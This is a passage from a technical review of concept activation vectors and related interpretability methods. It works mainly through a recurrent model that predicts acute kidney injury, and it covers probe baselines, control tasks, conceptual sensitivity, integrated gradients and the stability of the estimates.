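Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups other than the concept, so even a perfect classifier may have picked up a confound. The choice of controls also affects the score. In the two-unit example, the best classifier separates infected patients from ordinary controls with 91% accuracy. If the controls are instead the patients in shock and the spread within each group stays the same, the accuracy rises to 99%, although neither the network nor the infected patients have changed.

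Schnoor and colleagues suggest that accuracy can measure how far a network has encoded a concept, but this works only when the controls stay the same. In the first layer of the AKI model, the NSAID classifier is about 80% accurate and the antibiotics classifier 61%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents NSAIDs better than infection, because NSAID patients may differ more from their controls.

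### Information that is already in the input

The network's inputs include medication orders, and the analysts used the same orders to define the NSAID and antibiotics groups. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting traces of an order in the activations, even if the network had learned nothing about kidneys. For example, if an order for naproxen changes the activations in roughly the same way each time, a linear classifier can learn to detect that change.

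A network's activations can encode information that its task doesn't require. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures where the bars were red or green. Colour was unrelated to the correct answer, and the network classified every test picture correctly. A linear classifier could still identify the colour from the activations, and the colour directions passed the permutation test.

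The permutation test can't detect this problem because shuffling the labels destroys their connection to the input as well as any connection to what the network learned. A classifier that only recovers the drug order will still easily outperform one trained on shuffled labels, so analysts need other baselines.

One comparison is with a classifier fitted to the raw inputs. For NSAIDs, no fitting is needed, because checking whether the patient has had an NSAID yet separates the groups perfectly at any hour after the drug. The activations have lost information compared with the input. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's activations cannot gain information, because the complete input determines them. The paper treats the comparison with the input as a way to study how a model organises information it already has.

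A more useful version leaves out the drug orders. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether language models have seen particular exam questions in training, recommends comparing the activations with the strongest classifier the analyst can build from superficial differences between the two sets. For antibiotics, these differences could include the number of blood tests, the ward and the time since admission. If such a classifier also reached 65%, the activations would offer no evidence that the network had combined the signs of infection into anything beyond these differences.

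The analyst can also remove the NSAID order from the concept patients' records, run them through the network again and apply the existing classifier. If their scores fall to the level of the controls, the classifier was detecting the order. If the scores hardly change, it was detecting something that accompanies the drug, such as the type of patient who receives it. Most hours contain no drug order, so the altered records would not be unusual inputs for the network.

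The published results are weak evidence that the order matters. All the NSAID window scores are three to five percentage points higher when the window starts at the time the patient received the drug than when it covers the last 24 hours, which may include hours before that. Mincu and colleagues argue that their directions are not "feature detectors", because one patient's activations moved towards the antibiotics direction shortly before the kidney injury instead of when the antibiotic was ordered. This is evidence against the simplest kind of input recovery, but it comes from a single patient and a different concept.

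### Comparison with untrained networks

An analyst can check whether training contributed anything by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, running the same patients through it and fitting the same classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this as a routine test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for running many tests.

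One test fitted a classifier at every layer of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. It used 1,000 reviews and was repeated on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The classifiers on the trained model did much better than chance at every layer, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies, though the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. A random network preserves enough information about which words are in a review for a classifier to predict its tone.

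A second test used the classifier to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than layers of a random network. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, because much of it is already available in the numbers that represent each word. When a trained layer does not beat a random one, the analyst cannot credit the information to training.

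The AKI model would need the same test, which Mincu and colleagues do not report. A random network with three recurrent layers of 200 units might well separate NSAID patients from controls with an accuracy of 70% or more. If it did, the trained network's accuracies of 66% and 60% in the second and third layers would suggest that training had removed information about NSAIDs. The test requires no retraining, and with 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.01.

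### Control tasks

Language researchers call such a classifier a probe, and they have long suspected that some probes learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the network has encoded. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word the same random label wherever it occurred, from 1 to 45, the number of parts of speech in their data. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

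"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares two kinds of probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels assigned to words, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have reached its score by memorising words. This supports using linear classifiers for concept directions, although even the linear one memorised a good deal.

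Control tasks can also qualify the comparison with untrained networks. A linear probe identified parts of speech with an accuracy of 96.3% from Hewitt and Liang's untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Although the accuracies were nearly equal, the selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on what ELMo had learned about grammar.

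Adapting the method to patients requires a decision about what corresponds to a word. The obvious choice is the patient. The analyst gives each patient a random label, keeps it the same at every hour, and tests the classifier on left-out hours. A high score would show that the classifier can recognise patients, which is the danger of resampling by hour. If no patient appears in both the training and test data, the score will be close to 50% whatever the network does, and the control adds nothing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) had this problem with short word sequences. None of its test sequences appeared in the training data, so its control probes could not predict the random values at all.

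For drug orders, a better control is another drug. The analyst could choose a laxative about as common as NSAIDs and compare patients who received it before their kidney injury with patients who did not. If a classifier detected the laxative as well as NSAIDs, this would show that the layer retains information about drug orders in general. If NSAIDs were much easier to detect, the network would seem to treat them differently from the laxative, unless the NSAID patients also differed from their controls in other ways more than the laxative patients did.

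A third option is to control for time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations at successive positions in a language model's reasoning, where a probe could score well just by detecting the position. It therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, then subtracts the ROC AUC obtained with shuffled labels from the ROC AUC obtained with real ones. The average difference was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so the probes detected more than the position. In a clinical test, the analyst would shuffle labels among patients who are the same number of hours into their stay.

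Selectivity also has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on the control task may not be due to the probe. If a network represents each word distinctly, random labels for words will be easy to read from its activations, and selectivity will be low even for a good probe. The same would be true of a network that represented each drug distinctly. Low selectivity is therefore not evidence that a network has failed to learn the concept.

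### Why NSAID scores fall with depth

In the last 24 hours before AKI, accuracy for NSAIDs falls from 80% in the first layer to 60% in the third. Accuracy for antibiotics is 61%, 65% and 63% in the first, second and third layers, and their ROC AUC rises slightly at each layer. If both classifiers recovered drug orders from the input, both would probably lose accuracy in deeper layers.

The NSAID result may be partly due to the first layer being closest to the input. Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their probe predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first layer. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut. An NSAID order could provide the same kind of shortcut.

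The choice of controls would add to the fall. Everyone in both NSAID groups goes on to develop AKI, and the last layer may represent little besides the risk of AKI. This may also be why the AKI classifiers lose accuracy with depth.

The antibiotics classifier may keep its accuracy better in later layers because the concept is harder to recover from individual inputs. It covers many drugs, each with its own input, and some may appear only once or twice in the small group of patients used to fit a classifier. These patients have infection in common, which affects several measurements at once. Since infection can lead to AKI, combining those measurements in later layers could help the network predict AKI. If the network does combine them, the antibiotics direction would be better evidence that it has learned something than the NSAID direction, despite the lower accuracy for antibiotics in the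 first layer.

With the difference strategy, however, accuracy for NSAIDs falls from 75% in the first layer to 68% in the third, while ROC AUC barely changes, from 0.837 to 0.844. The patients are as easy to rank in the last layer as in the first, and only the cut-off gets worse, so the last layer still contains information about NSAIDs. The later layers may preserve the change since the patient received the drug but lose the lasting differences between the two groups, which the window strategy can also use.

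The rise for antibiotics is too small to need an explanation. If the groups were about as large as those for NSAIDs, the standard error of each accuracy would be close to four percentage points, about the same as the rise. The 19-point fall for NSAIDs is far larger, and testing random, untrained networks would also help explain it. If NSAID accuracy fell just as steeply with depth in those networks, the fall would come from the network's design rather than from anything it had learned about kidneys.

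### What the null result for sex shows

Mincu and colleagues warn against concluding from the sex classifiers that the model does not use the patient's sex, as a company might if it wanted to show its model was fair. They note that the selected patients may have been too varied, or that the time windows may have missed the hours when men and women differ.

The groups may also have been too small. If the 1,000 hours came from 100 patients and the correlation between a patient's hours was 0.8, the hours provided about as much information as 122 independent examples. A classifier would then need an accuracy of about 57% to be significant. If its true accuracy on new patients were 55%, the test would fail to detect this about 70% of the time.

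The test also covers only what a linear classifier can find in three layers. *Excess Separability* calls such a negative result weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen place. An analyst can use a small neural network as the classifier instead, but it needs more patients and is more likely to memorise them. When *Refit the Probe* tried this on its sequence models, the neural network scored slightly higher than the linear classifier on some models (0.969 against 0.961 in one case) and generally lower on others. The overall pattern of results stayed the same, but those models processed strings of symbols, not patient records.

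A network can even use information about sex in a way that removes it from the activations. Women have lower creatinine than men on average because they tend to have less muscle. Suppose the network estimates muscle mass from other measurements and has a unit that responds when creatinine is high for that muscle mass. The unit would be equally active in the men and women in this test, since they all develop kidney injury. The classifier would then be unable to distinguish the sexes, although muscle mass, which is closely related to sex, had affected every prediction.

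Fairness also does not depend on whether the network encodes sex. A model can work badly for women because doctors order fewer tests for them, even if nothing inside the model indicates who is a woman. Comparing the predictions for women and men is a more direct check of fairness than the failed classifiers. Mincu and colleagues report a ROC AUC of 0.8624 for women and 0.8445 for men, so they did not find the lower performance for women that had prompted the test. However, even with equal ROC AUCs, the model could miss AKI more often in one group at a given alarm threshold.

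A baseline on the raw inputs would make the null result more informative. If a linear classifier could predict these patients' sex from haemoglobin and the other measurements with, say, 80% accuracy, the method and the number of patients would evidently be adequate, and the network would have discarded or transformed the information. If that classifier also scored 50%, the test could not have detected sex in the activations through these measurements.

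## Whether the concept is present and whether it moves the prediction

Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to classify bars by orientation, and it also encoded their colour, which is irrelevant to the task. Finding that a network encodes a concept therefore does not show that the concept affects its predictions, or that a particular patient has the concept at a given time. Mincu and colleagues measure the concept's presence with temporal concept alignment (tCA) and its influence on the prediction with conceptual sensitivity (CS).

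### Temporal concept alignment

The simpler form of alignment compares the activation vector at hour $t$ with the concept direction $v$:

$$\text{tCA}(t) = \frac{a_t \cdot v}{\lVert a_t \rVert}$$

Because $v$ has length one, this is the cosine of the angle between the activations and $v$. It is negative when the activations point away from the concept. Each layer has its own curve over time.

Mincu and colleagues use a second form throughout, which replaces the activation vector with its change over a fixed lag $dt$:

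$$\text{tCA}_{dt}(t) = \frac{(a_t - a_{t-dt}) \cdot v}{\lVert a_t - a_{t-dt} \rVert}$$

They chose the lagged form for concepts that vary over time, such as an illness that gets worse. Like the difference strategy, it removes whatever stays constant in a patient. In the ventilated patient above, the kidney unit rises from 0.5 at hour 12 to 1.0 at hour 24, while the ventilator unit stays at 1. With the kidney direction $(1, 0)$, the first form gives 0.71 at hour 24, and the lagged form with $dt = 12$ gives 1.

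The lagged form becomes uninformative once the concept is steady. If this patient's creatinine stays at 2.0 for another day, the two activation vectors are nearly identical, and a tiny fluctuation determines the alignment. A change of $(-0.01, 0.02)$ gives an alignment of −0.45, although the kidney injury is as severe as before. A low value can therefore mean that the concept was never present or that it has been present for longer than the lag. Plotting both forms would help distinguish these cases.

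### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes for a small step along the concept direction:

$$\text{CS}(t) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a_t + \varepsilon v) - h(a_t)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(a_t) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast the output rises with each unit. Kim and colleagues use the logit as the output, which is the weighted total the network computes before converting it into a probability. Mincu and colleagues use the probability itself. The sign is the same either way because the probability always rises with the logit, but the size can differ greatly.

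The TCAV score depends only on the sign. If $X$ is the set of examples of a class, such as all hours followed by AKI, then

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of examples in } X \text{ with } \text{CS} > 0}{\text{number of examples in } X}$$

Kim and colleagues checked this score with their captioned pictures. For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy on pictures without captions and high TCAV scores for the picture concept. For cucumbers, both accuracy and the score rose as the training captions became less reliable.

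The TCAV score can still mislead, especially near the output, because it ignores how large the sensitivities are. If the chosen layer is followed only by a weighted sum with weights $w$ and the sigmoid $\sigma$, the gradient is $p(1-p)\,w$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The sensitivity is then $p(1-p)\,(w \cdot v)$, which has the same sign for every patient. The TCAV score is therefore 0 or 1 unless $w \cdot v$ is zero, so a negligible influence gets the same score as a decisive one in the same direction.

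### A patient with high alignment and zero sensitivity

In this invented example, a layer has two units, the infection direction is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the predicted risk is

$$h(a) = \sigma(3a_1 - 4a_2 + 3)$$

Over one day, a patient's activations move from $(0, 1)$ to $(4, 4)$. The change is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, so the lagged alignment is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.6}{5} = 1$$

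The first form of alignment also rises, from 0.60 to 0.99. By either measure, the patient now clearly shows the concept. But the weighted total is −1 at both times, so the predicted risk stays at 27%. The sensitivity is

$$0.27 \times 0.73 \times (3 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 0.6) = 0$$

Changing either of the two units alone changes the predicted risk. Infection raises both units in proportions that make their effects cancel in the later layers, so the prediction stays the same. Ranking the units by importance would not show this.

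### Results on the synthetic data

Mincu and colleagues first applied both measures to the artificial series with known change points. They used directions from the window strategy and a lag of 25 steps, and shifted the series so that every change point fell at step 50. Average alignment was negative before step 50 and then turned sharply positive.

The negative values are slightly surprising, because when the concept is absent at both ends of the lag, the change should be random and average close to zero. The activations may have kept moving away from the concept direction as the network processed more steps without a sine wave.

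The synthetic data can also be used to test whether a concept influences the prediction, because each label depends on only one of the two concepts. Sensitivity to the unrelated concept stayed close to zero at all steps, while sensitivity to the related one was low at first and became positive at the change point. The measure thus correctly identified the related concept, though the test was easy because the two concepts share no features.

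Mincu and colleagues interpret the low early sensitivity values as a sign that the concept was absent, but they also state that sensitivity cannot show whether a concept is present. The formula supports the second statement. Only a fully connected layer and $\sigma$ follow the last recurrent layer, so the sensitivity in that layer over time is a constant multiplied by $p(1-p)$. It is low before the change point because the predicted probability $p$ is close to 0.

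### Results on hospital patients

For AKI, the analysts used the direction from the last 24 hours before the injury, with a lag of 24 hours. They compared test patients 48 hours before stage 2 AKI and at the hour it occurred. Average alignment rose between the two times and was higher than in the controls.

The more specific finding, that alignment starts to rise about 48 hours before the injury, comes from a single patient's curve. That timing matches the 48-hour horizon of the training labels. The curve also followed the predicted risk, so a doctor who could already see that risk would learn little more from the curve.

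Sensitivity to the AKI direction was positive for every sample and time considered, as expected for a concept that repeats the training target. The third-layer result may also be weaker evidence than it appears, because if the model's output is a simple weighted sum of that layer's activations, the sensitivity must have the same sign for every patient.

The NSAID results were weaker. Average alignment was slightly higher two hours before AKI than when patients received the drug, but controls had similar values close to their own AKI. The approaching injury, rather than the drug, may therefore have raised the alignment. In one patient, alignment rose after the NSAID in all three layers and moved outside a band of one standard deviation, but about a third of normally distributed values fall outside such a band, so this threshold is easy to exceed.

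Measured by sensitivity, NSAIDs had a small effect at the time of AKI, with no clear pattern. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the direction may not represent NSAIDs properly, or that the drugs may have only a marginal influence on the model. Given the choice of controls, another possible explanation is that NSAIDs raise the predicted risk about as much as other causes of AKI do. The timing could also explain the small effect, because sensitivity shrinks when the model already predicts AKI with high confidence.

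A false alarm in one patient shows how a doctor might use alignment. Around hour 40, staff gave the patient an NSAID. Alignment with the NSAID direction rose as the model wrongly predicted AKI. In examples where the model predicted no AKI, alignment stayed flat or became negative. The drug is a plausible cause of the false alarm, but alignment measures only whether the concept is present. Deleting the NSAID order from the record, as suggested above for testing the classifier, would show whether the alarm depended on that order.

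For antibiotics, alignment was higher at the time of AKI than earlier, and Mincu and colleagues report that the concept influenced the predictions. In some patients, however, only some layers showed alignment. The NSAID controls showed that alignment can rise before AKI in patients who never received the drug, so the antibiotics result also depends on a comparison with controls at the same hour.

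### Why a small step can miss a large effect

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the predicted risk is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so the same concept can appear 25 times less influential at the higher risk. Mincu and colleagues suggest using the measures when the risk crosses an alarm threshold, where the gradient is larger. Using the logit avoids the problem but doesn't show how little the probability can still change. For example, raising the logit from 4 to 5 raises the risk only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

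More fundamentally, a small step does not measure the effect of removing the concept. Suppose a number $c$ from 0 to 1 gives how strongly the activations represent infection, and the predicted risk is $\sigma(10c - 5)$.

| Amount of infection | Predicted risk | Sensitivity | Change in risk if infection is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 | −49 percentage points |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.066 | −98.7 percentage points |

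The second patient's high risk depends almost entirely on infection, yet the sensitivity is only about one-fortieth of the first patient's. Ranking patients by sensitivity would therefore put them in the wrong order.

In a recurrent network, the step also changes the activations at only one hour, so a step on Wednesday doesn't measure how much an infection on Monday raised Wednesday's risk. Mincu and colleagues say the measure would need to be extended to relate changes in a concept over time to changes in the prediction.

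### Integrated gradients along a concept direction

A later method by Schrouff and colleagues combines concept directions with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs from a baseline activation $a'$ to the patient's activation $a$. Integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

$$\text{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha$$

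The first factor is how much further the patient lies along the concept direction than the baseline does. The integral is the prediction's average sensitivity to the concept along the path from the baseline to the patient. The result therefore depends on how strongly the concept is present, how much it influences the prediction, and which baseline is used.

One choice is to subtract some of the concept, with $a' = a - \lambda v$. The first factor is then $\lambda$, and the path follows the concept direction, so the integral is the total change in output divided by $\lambda$. This leaves

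$$\text{ICS} = h(a) - h(a')$$

which is the change in predicted risk between the patient's activation and the same activation with less of the concept. For the infected patient in the table, it gives 0.987 instead of 0.066. For the patient with perfect alignment and zero sensitivity, it gives zero, as it should. The analyst still has to choose $\lambda$. One version moves each example to the linear classifier's boundary, where the classifier cannot tell whether the concept is present.

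Another choice is a neutral baseline, where the model predicts 50%. For the last layer of a model with two classes, Schrouff and colleagues derive

$$\text{ICS} = \left(\frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 (p - 0.5)$$

The ICS is zero if the concept direction is at right angles to the output weights. However, it varies between patients only with their predicted risk. If the cosine between $v$ and $w$ is 0.5, two patients with a predicted risk of 90% both get an ICS of 0.10 for infection, even if only one of them is infected. Subtracting the concept is better for explaining one patient's prediction.

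### Tests against ground truth

The right answer is known for the bars. In the network trained on orientation, colour got significant TCAV scores in two of the three layers. Its influence was positive in the first two layers and negative in the third, but its sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation. With ICS, colour scored close to zero, while orientation contributed about +50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones.

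In a second test, Schrouff and colleagues compared a concept's scores in two networks, where the concept was relevant to only one network's task. The images were photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, and one network was trained to name the object and the other to name the scene. A TCAV score should be 1 for a relevant concept and 0.5 for an irrelevant one, but irrelevant concepts usually scored 0 or 1. With ICS, irrelevant concepts scored close to zero and relevant concepts scored above zero.

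The advantage shrinks when the layer is large and the examples are few. On the bars, reducing the number of examples per unit from 30 to 0.1 cut the difference between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. The AKI direction came from 161 hospital stays in a layer of 200 units, or 0.8 stays per unit. Schrouff and colleagues improved the results for photographs by adding flipped and recoloured copies, but there is no obvious equivalent for patient records.

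They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with explanations of the class as a whole, and 82% when they also had ICS scores for each picture. On the pictures the network got wrong, participants' accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, and the increase was not significant. Doctors need the most help with such cases. The study did not test doctors or patient records.

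Researchers can also remove a concept and measure how the predictions change, without computing a gradient. When Yeo and colleagues set the patterns in their autoencoder's dictionary to zero in order of importance, the predictions worsened steadily, and by more than when they removed patterns in random order. However, zeroing a pattern or subtracting a large amount of a concept can produce activations that no real patient's data would produce, and the network's response to those may not reflect how it makes predictions for real patients.

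### TCAV scores in an ECG model

In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) used the original TCAV score to examine a commercial model that uses ten-second ECGs to detect a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They counted the ventricle as weak if its ejection fraction was 40% or less, meaning that each beat pumps out at most 40% of the blood in the chamber. The model's score had a ROC AUC of 0.971 among 681 patients at one Korean hospital, 98 of whom had the condition.

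The researchers built nine concepts from a public collection of labelled ECGs, choosing findings that doctors already associate with the condition. The network has four blocks of layers, and the first gave the highest scores for six of the concepts:

| Concept | TCAV score in the first block |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block (delayed conduction to the left ventricle) | 0.984 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 0.974 |
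| Abnormal T wave | 0.964 |
| Abnormal Q wave | 0.926 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 0.922 |
| Left axis deviation | 0.816 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model "primarily relied on" well-established ECG features, but the scores support a weaker claim. For example, a small step towards left bundle branch block would raise the output in about 98% of the examples. The narrow confidence interval, from 0.978 to 0.990, shows that this share is stable, but the rise could be tiny in every example. To show that the model relied "primarily" on these features, the researchers would also need to compare them with whatever else the model uses, and they tested only concepts they expected to matter.

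Random concepts, used as a comparison for the nine, had little importance in the first and last blocks, so an arbitrary direction is unlikely to have scored as high as the nine there. But the random examples had none of the nine findings, so the nine directions may share a large component for "abnormal ECG". Relative directions would largely remove that component. Testing the model on patients with none of the nine findings would show more directly how much the model depends on those findings.

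Lee and colleagues also used the scores to choose a block for sorting 123 ECGs that the model had classified as positive into five groups. They chose the first block because they took its high scores to mean that it matched medical knowledge most closely. However, a TCAV score measures the direction of influence, not how well a layer represents a finding. Several of the researchers are affiliated with Medical AI, the company that makes the software. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not explain predictions for individual patients and suggest adding one that does.

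### Tracing when a risk factor becomes critical

*Temporal Concept Tracing* (Badhon, Bozdag and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to explain AKI predictions for individual patients. The network makes its prediction using a concept bottleneck, a layer that learns localised patterns, such as sudden physiological changes, from intensive-care data without concept labels. A gradient-based method then identifies which risk factors matter for a patient and when they become critical, and a medical language model turns the result into a written explanation.

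On MIMIC-IV, they report better results than occlusion and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. They compared processing time, how much the prediction changes without the most important inputs, and how much it changes when only those inputs remain. The last two measures address a weakness of conceptual sensitivity, which does not measure the effect of removing inputs. But the method builds the bottleneck into the model, whereas a concept activation vector can test a model that a hospital already uses.

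## Whether the result survives new samples, layers and retrained models

Suppose an analyst reports that infection raises the predicted risk in the AKI model, based on one set of controls, one layer and one trained network. Drawing new controls, testing the next layer or retraining the network could change the result, and sometimes even reverse its sign.

### Drawing new controls

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how TCAV scores vary when only the random controls change. They warn that a score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in the next, with the same network and concept set.

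The effect is easy to calculate for the difference of means. The concept mean stays fixed, so only the control mean varies from draw to draw. If $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the control activations and the $N$ controls are independent, then

$$\text{total variance of } (\bar a_c - \bar a_r) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_r)}{N}$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the variances of the individual units. Doubling the number of controls halves the variance.

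Logistic regression has no such formula for its weights, so Wenkmann and Garreau prove a result for large $N$. If $w_N$ is the weight vector fitted with $N$ controls and $w_\infty$ is the vector it approaches, then $\sqrt{N}\,(w_N - w_\infty)$ approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance. The variance of $w_N$ therefore also falls roughly as $1/N$. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The random controls lie on every side of the concept mean, so no flat boundary through that mean has all the controls on one side.
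- The classifier's constant falls at the right rate to offset the growing majority of controls.
- The weights settle on a fixed limit as $N$ grows.
- Extreme activations are rare. This is true of any network whose activations are bounded.

The theorem relies heavily on its third assumption, that the weights approach a limit, because it proves only how fast they approach it. The proof also assumes that the controls are independent draws. Hours from the same patient are not independent, so for hospital data $N$ is closer to the number of control patients than to the number of control hours. The theorem applies to the weights before the analyst scales them to length one, but scaling keeps the $1/N$ rate unless the limit is zero.

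To test the theory, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 directions at each of several values of $N$ from 10 to 300, and repeated this ten times. They used photographs, census data on income, and film reviews, and also tested models that combine images with text. They then fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the variances. If the variance fell purely as $1/N$, $b$ would be 0 and the variance would fall 30-fold between 10 and 300 controls. The table shows their curves for one layer of an image network and the fall in variance each implies.

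| Method | Fitted variance | Fall from 10 to 300 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $7.24/N + 0.011$ | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.100$ | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 1.6-fold |

"Roughly $1/N$" is therefore a reasonable description for the difference of means but optimistic for the support vector machine. The original software fits the support vector machine with a randomised procedure, which may add variation that more controls cannot remove. The theorem also applies to very large $N$, and 300 may not be large enough.

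### Why the TCAV score can stay unstable

Conceptual sensitivity is the dot product of the gradient and the concept direction, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The variance of the TCAV score doesn't follow this pattern because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

Estimating the concept direction from a new sample can move the TCAV score from one extreme to the other. In the invented network from the previous section, infection had no effect on the predicted risk. The weighted total was $3a_1 - 4a_2 + 3$ and the infection direction was $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the sensitivity was exactly zero for every patient. An analyst who estimates the direction from a sample might get $(0.81, 0.59)$. The weighted total then rises by 0.07 per unit step for every patient, and the TCAV score is 1. Another sample might give $(0.79, 0.61)$, in which case the total falls by 0.07 and the score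 is 0. More controls bring both estimates closer to the true direction, but the remaining error is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

Wenkmann and Garreau use the term "borderline points" for examples whose sensitivity is at or near zero. When the true sensitivity is small but not zero, enough controls will eventually give the right sign, but this can take a great many. For example, if the true sensitivity is a tenth of the standard deviation of the estimate from 100 controls, that estimate has the right sign only 54% of the time. Getting the sign right 98% of the time takes about 40,000 controls.

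In the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score usually fell at first and then levelled off. With logistic regression, the fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of about 0.04 in one layer of the image network and 0.15 in one layer of a language model. In the worst case, a support vector machine on the income data, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.31, so a single score of 0.7 would mean very little.

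For a stable direction, they recommend the difference of means with as many random controls as the budget allows. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the controls into several separate sets, computing a score with each and averaging the scores. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 20 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.034. But dividing the controls makes each set smaller and each direction noisier, which makes the signs of weak sensitivities closer to random and moves the average score towards 0.5. The analyst should therefore report the size of the sets along with the score.

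### When the concept set is the limit

All of this holds the concept patients fixed, but they are a sample too. If a new study would draw new concept patients as well, the total variance of the difference of means is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_c)}{n_c} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_r)}{n_r}$$

with $n_c$ concept patients and $n_r$ controls. Mincu and colleagues had 81 and 80 for AKI. If the two groups vary equally, an unlimited supply of controls would only halve the variance. Matching makes even this hard to achieve, because each additional control would be a poorer match than the ones already chosen.

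Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets gave more stable directions. They point out that a larger set is not necessarily a better one. In the AKI study, for example, adding more surgical patients who received cefazolin as a precaution would make the antibiotics direction more precise but move it further from infection. A biased or deliberately skewed set of controls can also give a stable direction.

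*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) measures stability by the cosine between directions for the same concept from different runs. This check could also be used on hospital data. The 100 bootstrap samples in the AKI study vary both the concept examples and the controls, so Mincu and colleagues could have reported the average cosine between the 100 directions without fitting anything new. A high average would show that the direction is stable for patients like these, but it would not detect a bias that all the samples share.

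### Moving to another layer

An analyst who finds a stable infection direction in the first layer might expect the second layer's infection direction to mean the same thing. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) defines two directions as consistent if a step along the first, passed through the computation between the layers, always produces the same result as a step along the second.

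In most networks, a step along a concept vector in one layer has no exact equivalent in the next. For example, a common type of unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a step raises the input by 1, the output rises by 1 for a patient whose input was 2 but stays at zero for a patient whose input was −3, so no single step in the next layer can match both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact agreement requires the computation between layers to be linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step. They also show that exact agreement is impossible through a sigmoid, the function that controls the gates in LSTMs and GRUs. The three layers of the AKI model therefore can't be expected to agree exactly.

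What matters more in practice is how often the layers disagree about whether a concept raises or lowers the output. To find out, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of computer-drawn images in which each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. They also tested a network trained on ordinary photographs. For each pair of a concept and a class, they calculated

$$S = \lvert 2(p - 0.5) \rvert$$

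where $p$ is the share of layers whose TCAV score is higher than the score for random directions. $S$ is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for photographs, so most layers agreed most of the time. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% of those for photographs scored 0.5 or less, which means that a quarter or more of the layers pointed the other way.

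A concept's influence can change sign between layers even when classifiers detect the concept accurately. In Elements, classifiers detected every shape with more than 93% accuracy at each layer tested, yet for the class "solid red squares", crosses had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

Two layers can disagree without either being wrong, because each may represent a different aspect of the concept. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match the "car" direction at different layers, the images from early layers showed box-like shapes and those from later layers showed whole sections of cars. In the AKI model, an early infection direction might similarly represent fever and a fast pulse, and a later one the risk that goes with them. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. Reporting only the layer with the expected sign makes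 the problem worse, because readers can't tell that the others disagreed.

### Concepts that occur together

A direction can also represent a second concept besides the one it is named after, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. Colour and shape were unrelated in the first, only triangles could be red in the second, and all triangles and no other objects were red in the third. The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" directions rose with each version, and in the third it was almost as high as the cosine between two directions for the same concept.

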